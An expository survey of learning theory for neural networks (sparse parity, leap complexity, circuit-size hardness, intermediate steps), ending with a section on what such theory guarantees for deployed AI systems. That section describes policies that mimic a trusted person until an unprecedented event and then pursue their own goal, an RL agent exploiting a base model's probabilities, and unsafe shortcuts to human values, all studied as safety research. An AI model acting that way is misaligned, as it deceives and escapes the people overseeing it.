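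To see why, we can write bits and labels as +1 and −1, so the parity over a set S of inputs is the product χ_S(x) of those inputs. The lower bound for fixed kernels already used the fact that different parities are uncorrelated on random inputs. They are uncorrelated because their product is another parity, which is +1 and −1 equally often.

Since y has only two values, any query has the form q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), with b between −1 and 1. If the target is χ_S, the exact answer is E[a] + E[b·χ_S]. Only the second term depends on S. Because the parities behave like perpendicular unit vectors,

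Σ_S (E[b·χ_S])² ≤ E[b²] ≤ 1.

The second term can therefore exceed τ for at most 1/τ² parities. For all the others, E[a] is a valid answer. Receiving it rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, so a learner with N candidates needs about N·τ² queries.

An average over m examples has a sampling error of about 1/√m, so τ² corresponds to 1/m. The number of queries times the number of examples per query must be about N. For 10 relevant bits out of 100, a learner that uses 1,000 examples per query needs about 17 billion queries. If any subset of the 100 inputs may be relevant, N is 2^100 and the task is infeasible.

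### When the limit applies to gradient descent

For each weight, the gradient of the average loss is the average of some function of x and y, so a gradient step amounts to one query per weight. For a single ReLU unit with equal incoming weights and 10 relevant inputs out of 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the label has magnitude about 5 × 10^(−8) for a relevant input and about a tenth of that for an irrelevant one. Distinguishing a signal this small from sampling noise takes about 200 trillion examples.

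Networks learn sparse parities when n and k are small. When Barak, Edelman and others trained many standard architectures on them in 2022, the loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The training time grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. Guess and check needs far fewer examples. Ten ReLU units with whole-number weights from −9 to 9 can compute the parity of ten bits, so the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues applies. For a student with 1,000 hidden units, about 600,000 examples are enough for 1% error, although guess and check would need an astronomical number of draws. In this case, training is very different from sampling from the prior over functions.

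Whether the limit provably applies to gradient descent depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the computer rounds gradients (Abbe, Kamath, Malach, Sandon and Srebro, 2021). If bρ² is large enough, rounding hides the sampling noise, and stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. If bρ is small enough, a single example changes the average gradient by more than the rounding does. A suitable network can then extract individual examples from its gradients and simulate any learning algorithm that works from examples.

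With a million examples per batch and a precision of 0.01, for instance, bρ² is 100. With 100 examples per batch and a precision of 10^(−7), bρ is only 0.00001. Much ordinary training uses small batches and fine precision, so the statistical query limit does not strictly apply to it. But fine precision helps only a network built to exploit it, and the networks of Barak and others took about as long as the limit would suggest.

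### A network that imitates any learner

Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that for any problem some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network that learns the same problem by stochastic gradient descent, with starting weights computable in polynomial time. The designer chooses the starting weights so that each gradient step stores the current example in certain weights, and the rest of the network runs the algorithm on the stored examples. For noiseless parity, the network would store a few hundred examples and then perform Gaussian elimination.

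Drawing weights at random would not produce this network in practice. But its existence means that, without further conditions, "what gradient descent can learn" is the same as "what any efficient algorithm can learn". The phrase therefore doesn't distinguish deep learning from other efficient methods, and it can't help identify the frugal universal prior that Kosoy is looking for. A description of a class that training can reach has to specify the architecture and the distribution of starting weights.

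A conference tutorial hosted by the IEEE Information Theory Society (2020) ties the inductive bias closely to local search, partly because learning even modestly sized networks is intractable in general. Abbe and Sandon show that the same local search can have almost any bias, depending on where it starts.

### Would a better optimiser help?

Where gradient descent fails to find the smallest circuit, another efficient method might succeed. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines two versions of this task that computer scientists have studied. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given the complete table of a function's outputs, whether a circuit of size at most s computes the function. In the partial version, only some inputs and their labels are given, as they are to a learner.

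MCSP belongs to NP because a proposed circuit is easy to check. Jacot notes that nobody knows whether it is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) gives evidence that it is, by showing that the NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula reduces to MCSP if circuits have access to a shared random function. Theorists have proved that the partial version is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient randomised algorithms for all of NP.

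A similar problem is to decide whether some short program prints a given string within a time limit. Goldberg and colleagues report that nobody knows whether this problem is NP-complete. If secure one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

A learner does not have to find the smallest circuit, since a somewhat larger one that fits the data also generalises. Cryptography gives a reason to think that no efficient algorithm can always find even this larger circuit. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a short secret key, but without the key no efficient method can tell its outputs from random ones. One likely example is the first output bit of the AES cipher with a fixed unknown key of 128 bits. About 9,300 examples are enough to determine this function to 1% error, yet nobody has published an efficient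 way to predict it better than by guessing. Murray and Williams point out in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* that a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would mean that no pseudorandom functions exist.

More data can sometimes replace computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) studies classes whose functions equal 1 on only a limited number of inputs, so a learner with enough examples can do well by memorising them. No such shortcut is known for noisy sparse parity.

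These arguments rest on unproved assumptions, and one well-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It held that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas with three variables per clause (3-SAT) in less than exponential time. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof by an AI model. The disproof removes the premise of some hardness results about circuits. One is a 2020 proof by Ilango, cited in Carmosino, Dang and Jackman's *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, that the partial problem is hard if the hypothesis holds. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) also relied on the hypothesis. The NP-hardness of the partial problem does not depend on it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního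 času*, the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it leaves open whether P equals NP.

Learning with errors is a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes a quantum algorithm that an Anthropic model found for structured versions of this problem. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Neither report mentions parity modulo 2.

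*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still lists a polynomial-time learner for noisy parity as an open question. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy $k$-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes a wide consensus that parities over all n inputs are hard to learn even if only about one label in √n is wrong, which is 1% of the labels for 10,000 inputs. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) supports the low-noise conjecture by deriving it from the assumed hardness of two problems about error-correcting codes.

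An unconditional proof that a learning task has no small circuits is far off. It would need lower bounds on circuit size that grow faster than any polynomial. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a November 2026 proof contains a lower bound of n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, on circuits that check a list for duplicates. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear.

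### Functions that training can build up

Some functions of ten hidden inputs are easy for gradient descent. Compare the parity x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ with the staircase function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

where the learner again does not know which ten of the 100 inputs are involved. The label correlates with x₁ alone, so gradient descent quickly increases the weights on x₁. Once the hidden units respond to x₁, the gradient for the weights on x₂ contains the product x₁x₂, which also correlates with the label. Each input that the network has found makes the next one visible. With the pure parity, no product of fewer than ten inputs correlates with the label, so there is nothing to start from.

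Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz turned this into a measure of difficulty called the leap. Every function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of parities over some sets S₁, …, S_r. Put these sets in order and count how many new inputs each one adds to those before it. The leap is the largest of these counts, for the order that makes it smallest:

Leap(f) = min over orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

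In 2023 they conjectured that if only a few of the d inputs are relevant, training a fully connected network by stochastic gradient descent takes time d^max(Leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this to d = 100.

| Function | Leap | Conjectured time, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase with ten steps | 1 | 10^4 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 10^4 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 3 | 10^6 |
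| Parity of ten inputs | 10 | 10^20 |

They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure. A year earlier they had proved that two-layer networks in the feature-learning limit can learn from a number of examples proportional to d only if the leap is 1. A leap of 1 is also sufficient, apart from exceptional choices of the coefficients.

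Gradient descent finds the staircase much faster than the parity, even though the staircase has the longer description. Specifying the target staircase takes 66 bits, because the order of its inputs matters, compared with 44 for the parity. The staircase also needs a larger circuit, because it has to add up the partial products. A learner biased towards short descriptions would therefore favour the parity.

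Functions with few relevant inputs and a small leap could be a starting point for defining a class that training can learn. The class can be defined without reference to training, and its sample complexity is low. Any true-or-false function of 10 out of 100 bits takes at most 1,068 bits to describe, so about 74,500 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, whatever the function's leap. Whether gradient descent finds the function in reasonable time does depend on its leap, but for the networks in use this is a conjecture extrapolated from two-layer networks with independent inputs.

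How fast a network learns also depends on the training procedure. Dandi and others showed in 2024 that two-layer networks learn some functions of Gaussian inputs much faster than the leap predicts if they are trained on the same batch more than once.

The leap also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose each of the 100 inputs is +1 with probability 75% instead of 50%. The parity of ten of them then has a covariance of about 0.0015 with each relevant input and none with the others, so several million examples are enough to identify all ten. Changing the distribution does not change the function, its shortest program or its smallest circuit. So a ranking of functions that ignores the input distribution cannot predict what gradient descent will learn, and a class that matches training has to include assumptions about the inputs.

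### Parity and protein structure

According to an argument from an online forum, no existing notion of simplicity makes sparse parity complicated and protein structure prediction simple. Networks fail to learn sparse parity, even though a tiny circuit can compute it. But they learned from noisy data to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem that decades of research and supercomputer simulation had not solved.

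The argument's one error is its claim that networks need exponential size to learn sparse parity in practice. Ten hidden units can represent the parity of ten bits. Kou, Chen, Gu and Kakade proved in 2024 that a two-layer network trained with a variant of gradient descent can learn a parity of k bits with a number of units that depends only on k. Training needs about n^(k−1) examples, where n is the number of inputs. The limits are therefore data and training time. Both are polynomial in n for any fixed k, and the problem becomes infeasible only as k grows.

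With this correction, the challenge still applies to program length and circuit size, since no known predictor of protein structure is nearly as small as 44 bits or 36 nodes. The leap suggests an answer. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together during evolution, so simple statistics about pairs of positions reveal part of the structure. In 2011, Morcos, Weigt and others predicted many contacts from such statistics without a deep network. A network can learn these pairwise signals first and build on them, whereas finding only some of the parity's relevant bits doesn't improve its predictions. This explanation is plausible but informal, because the inputs for proteins are not independent, the relevant ones are not few, and nobody has calculated a leap for them.

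### Showing the intermediate steps

If a parity is hard because nothing rewards partial progress, then training data that show partial results should make it easy. Suppose each example lists the product of the first two relevant inputs, then the product of that result and the third, and so on up to the label. Each of the nine steps multiplies two signs already in the example. At each step the learner has to find the right pair among fewer than 6,000, which adds up to about 48,000 candidate pairs over all the steps. Without the partial results, it would have to find the right set of inputs among 17 trillion.

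Kim and Suzuki proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can use intermediate results to learn the parity efficiently. Without these results, any gradient method of limited precision needs a very large number of updates. When training includes them and supplies the correct earlier results at each step of the chain, the transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update. It can also learn efficiently when it generates the whole chain itself, if it gets additional data for checking its steps.

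The same idea applies to circuits in general. Joshi, Srebro and others (2025) studied learners that see every step of a computation. Learning is then tractable whenever a single step is easy to learn, although learning from the final answers alone can be intractable. For example, if the data show the value of every node in a small circuit, a learner can learn each node separately without solving the minimum circuit size problem. This may partly explain why language models learn more than the hardness results suggest, since much of their training text contains worked solutions.

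Tsilivis, Malach and others (2025) considered training data in which worked solutions are rare, so most examples give only the parity and a few also show the steps. Next-token prediction alone cannot learn the task from such data without extreme resources, but the model succeeds if reinforcement learning follows. To see why, suppose the model writes out the steps 10% of the time and is then always right, and otherwise guesses and is right half the time. Each round of training on only its correct answers doubles the odds that it writes out the steps, so after five rounds it does so 78% of the time.

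This mechanism needs some initial examples that show the steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and others (2026) instead analysed a transformer that must follow a path through a graph, never sees a worked solution, and is rewarded only for its final answer. They proved that it can learn to write out the path one point at a time and then handle longer paths than those in training. It does so only if enough of the training problems have short paths. As the share of short paths goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

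## What would a known class guarantee about a deployed system?

Suppose someone writes down a prior for the networks in use and proves that training behaves like a learner with that prior. An Occam bound would then limit the error rate on new examples from the same source as the training data. But people also use AI systems on other kinds of input, in settings where one error does permanent damage, and for tasks in which the system's actions change the inputs it receives next. A known prior helps with these problems, but solving each one also requires assumptions about the world.

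### Rules that agree on all the training data

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A rule that looks at the animal and a rule that looks at the ground then give every training image the same label. A Bayesian learner compares the two rules by

odds after the data = prior odds × (probability of the labels under one rule / probability under the other).

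The ratio in brackets is 1, so the prior odds stay the same however many images the learner sees. If the prior gives each rule the weight 2^(−length), a rule that is 20 bits shorter than another is favoured by about a million to one. If the animal rule is shorter by that much, the learner will label the first cow on a beach correctly. But the ground rule may well be the shorter one, since it only has to check whether a picture is mostly green, and with the same 20-bit advantage it would lead the learner to call the cow a camel.

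Knowing that networks are biased toward simple functions therefore isn't enough to predict what they will do on new kinds of input. We would need to know the prior itself, and far more precisely than an error bound requires. With 50,000 examples, a mistake of 100 bits in a description length changes the Occam bound by only 0.14 percentage points, but it changes the odds between two rules by a factor of about 10^30. Translating a rule from one programming language to another can easily change its description length by more than 100 bits.

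For a learner that weighs programs, such rivals always exist. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from any program that predicts a trusted person's actions and modifies it to behave identically until an unprecedented event, then pursue a chosen goal as effectively as possible. If describing the event, the goal and the search for a good plan takes Δ extra bits, the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and it keeps this relative weight until the event occurs. More training data helps only by including the simple events, so that they are no longer unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

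We can get a guarantee by assuming that the correct model is also the simplest. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that minimises its training loss plus a penalty on a measure of complexity. The paper assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same when the inputs change, and that the correct model is the simplest of those that fit the original distribution best. If every other best-fitting model is more complex by at least a fixed amount, the excess loss on the new inputs falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Without that fixed gap, the guarantee still holds if the best-fitting models that are nearly as simple as the correct one also have nearly the same parameters, but the loss falls more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover models with more parameters than training examples, which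 excludes most large networks.

Ge and colleagues also trained an image generator on pictures of circles that varied in size, colour and background. The pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations, and the generator drew the other four correctly. In a simplified version, small networks learned to copy three numbers. Networks that had also learned to give wrong outputs on the unseen combinations had larger weights, which fits the assumption that the right rule is simplest. However, these networks had to fit extra data with mostly arbitrary distortions, so larger weights are unsurprising. The experiment doesn't show whether a shortcut, such as looking at the ground, would also need larger weights.

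### A billion bits of permitted error

*From SLT to AIT* gives bounds on a Bayesian learner's total loss that hold even when the inputs change. Suppose the bound is a billion bits, which is less than a tenth of the storage needed for a language model with 7 billion weights at 2 bits each. Over a trillion predictions, the average loss per prediction is then at most 0.001 bits.

The bound on total loss still permits many mistakes. Each wrong answer loses at least one bit, so there can be up to a billion of them. If the learner is so confident in a wrong answer that it gives the correct one a probability of one in a billion, it loses 30 bits, and the bound permits 33 million such errors. They can come at any time, even after a long record of perfect predictions, because perfect predictions add nothing to the total. The ground rule, for example, loses nothing until the first cow on a beach. The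 bound would have to be below one bit to exclude even one wrong answer.

Bounds on the error rate have the same weakness. An error rate of 0.1% means about a thousand errors in a million actions. AISI notes that continuing to train a system on the inputs it receives in deployment reduces distribution shift, but gives only an average-case guarantee, so individual errors can still occur. It asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the cases where it fails.

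### When a system can ask for help

Stronger guarantees are possible if the system can decline to act and has a safe fallback. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that acts for T rounds, where each action carries some risk of catastrophe. The agent never observes these risks, but it can ask a mentor, such as a human driver, who shows it what to do. To limit the effect of novelty, the paper assumes that copying the mentor's action from one situation into another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

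A mentor and a limit on novelty are not enough by themselves to prevent catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, the wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and has a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle. An agent that asks only 100 questions in a million rounds has to guess almost everywhere. It is wrong about half the time, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about four in a million, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any agent that asks questions in a share of rounds that falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

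The guarantee depends on the agent knowing a class of policies that contains the mentor's. If this class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated, the agent's total added risk approaches zero as T grows, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor. The agent makes few mistakes because it takes a weighted vote among the policies in the class. It also limits the harm from each mistake by asking whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action.

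*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows that other learners can replace the vote. If a learner makes at most R mistakes and the agent asks about any situation farther than ε from the relevant earlier ones, the total added risk is at most L·ε·R. If a characterisation of deep learning limited the number of mistakes a network makes, a rule for asking questions could turn that limit into a guarantee against catastrophe.

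The agent may need to ask a very large number of questions when situations have many features. With 1,000 mistakes and L = 1, keeping the added risk to 1% requires ε = 0.00001. Covering all situations at that spacing takes about 10^5 questions for one feature and 10^50 for ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new situation is from the old ones, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem.

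### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian learner can detect unfamiliar situations without measuring distances. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator using several models of the demonstrator. It drops a model only when that model's weight falls below a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all better-ranked models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives braking 90% and turning 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the learner brakes with probability 60%, turns with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%.

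This learner requires much less knowledge of the prior. Suppose two models agree on all the data so far and differ in length by 20 bits. With α at one in ten million, the learner keeps considering both, whichever is shorter, and is likely to ask the first time they strongly disagree. The designer needs only an upper limit on how much less probable the right model can be than its rivals, rather than the exact odds.

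If the true demonstrator has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it always remains among the candidates the imitator considers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions become rarer over time, and that an event extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. These theorems assume that the class contains the demonstrator's exact policy, and choosing α requires an estimate of w.

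In a simulation with 531,441 possible models of a travel agent, the learner asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. Here the bound is about 2 × 10^50, which is vacuous because each probability is at most 1 and the sum over 32,768 steps therefore cannot exceed 32,768. The method may work much better than its guarantee suggests.

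### Actions that cannot be undone

A learner that acts can fail even if it knows its hypothesis class exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two possible environments. Suppose that in one, choosing action A first leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and choosing action B first leads to a reward of 0, while in the other the results are reversed. Over T rounds, a learner that chooses A with probability p has an expected regret of about (1 − p)·T in one environment and p·T in the other, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. The class has only two members and the first action reveals which one is true, but by then the learner can no longer change its rewards.

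Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets from time to time. Others compare the agent only with the best it can still do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that this comparison counts an agent as successful even after it has ruined everything.

The theorem uses a mentor and defines regret as how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. With n features, regret grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from other factors. For ten features and a million rounds, this is about 530,000, so even without the other factors the agent could lose about half the available reward. The average regret eventually approaches zero, and the theorem allows infinitely many situations.

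A guarantee from supervised learning doesn't carry over to an agent either, because a mistake can take the agent to situations outside its training data. Suppose a network copies a human driver and errs in 0.1% of the situations the driver meets. One error may put the car somewhere the driver never goes, and the network may then err at every remaining step. Cohen and colleagues cite a bound by Ross and Bagnell of T²ε errors in an episode of T steps, where ε is the error rate in situations the driver meets. In this example, the bound allows 10 errors in 100 steps and an error at every step in 1,000 steps. If the agent can approximately recover from mistakes, a better training procedure reduces the bound to Tε, or one error in 1,000 steps.

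The problem is worse when an agent searches for high reward. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from a base model that imitates people. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of one in a million. This raises the base model's supervised loss by only about a millionth of a bit. A new policy that always takes the action diverges from the base model by only 20 bits, although its divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

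In their 2024 paper on this kind of training, Cohen and colleagues use the modified programs described above to show that the problem is general. After any new event with a short description, some policy can achieve nearly the highest possible reward while diverging from a Bayesian base model by only about Δ bits. Such a policy may be dangerous if the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral as the base, the trained agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. Cohen and colleagues call the results bad but not catastrophic. They propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy instead, but its exact version requires too much computation to test.

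### When the intended solution is not the simplest

So far, the unwanted rule has fitted the training data as well as the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that an unsafe solution can win even when it fits the data worse. Developers try to align language models mainly by shaping their training data, for example with example answers and human ratings. Suppose they do this perfectly, so that the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that gets most cases right may be much simpler than the intended one. The free energy formula of singular learning theory implies that a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen enough data against it.

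Rare failures can persist even after training on a lot of data. Suppose the shortcut's learning coefficient is lower by 10, and it incurs one extra unit of log-loss on one example in ten million. If we ignore the smaller terms, the formula favours the shortcut until the learner has seen about two billion examples. The cases the shortcut gets wrong could include the ones where an error is irreversible.

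The argument assumes that training behaves like the Bayesian learner and that unsafe shortcuts are simpler in the relevant sense. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support the first assumption with experiments by Carroll and others on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution with a low estimated coefficient and then moved to a more complex one. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks, so the experiments support the mechanism without showing that it favours unsafe solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for the second assumption informally, without measuring whether shortcuts to human values are simpler.

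Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry that fine-tuning for safety changes a model only superficially, since other researchers have found it easy to undo. In a new situation, a system might then keep its abilities but lose its intended aims. Tests can miss this because two networks with the same test results may compute their answers differently. They therefore call for a theory of how patterns in the data shape a network's internal algorithms, and how those algorithms determine its behaviour on new inputs. For reinforcement learning, the theory must also cover how the model's actions change the data it learns from.

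### How much can partial knowledge do?

Some researchers doubt that alignment needs such a theory, because machine learning has reached its present abilities with very little theoretical understanding, and empirical alignment methods may continue to work too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers built steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. Fatal accidents prompted the investigations into steam engine safety, and waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about errors we could not recover from.

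Another view is that the theory may be out of reach, so effort should go into policy and safeguards during use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to interpretable structure that others have found in large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

Partial knowledge can already be useful, however. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimate how a small change in the weight of each training example would change measurements of a network's internal structure. To a first approximation,

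change in the measurements = χ × change in the data weights,

where χ is a matrix of estimated sensitivities. Approximately inverting χ gives the change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network. In a language model with three million weights, they used this method to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

Wang and Murfet also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could fit the original training data perfectly by checking whether the brackets nest properly, or by checking only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string "())(" passes the counting test but not the nesting test. Wang and Murfet estimated how each example affected the learning coefficient of each solution, and changed the data to make the unwanted solution more complex. As predicted, this changed the share of networks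 that learned each algorithm. The prediction came from the theory of Bayesian learning, but the networks were trained in the ordinary way.

Anyone who can name the unwanted rule can collect examples that separate it from the intended one. Suppose the ground rule starts with a 20-bit advantage, and each photograph of a cow on sand is half as probable under it as under the animal rule. Twenty photographs make the odds even, and forty make them a million to one in favour of the animal rule. A rough idea of the learner's bias is enough to decide which photographs to take, and a few extra do no harm. But this works only for rules that someone has thought of. Wang and Murfet likewise needed trained examples of both bracket algorithms before they could work out how to change the data.
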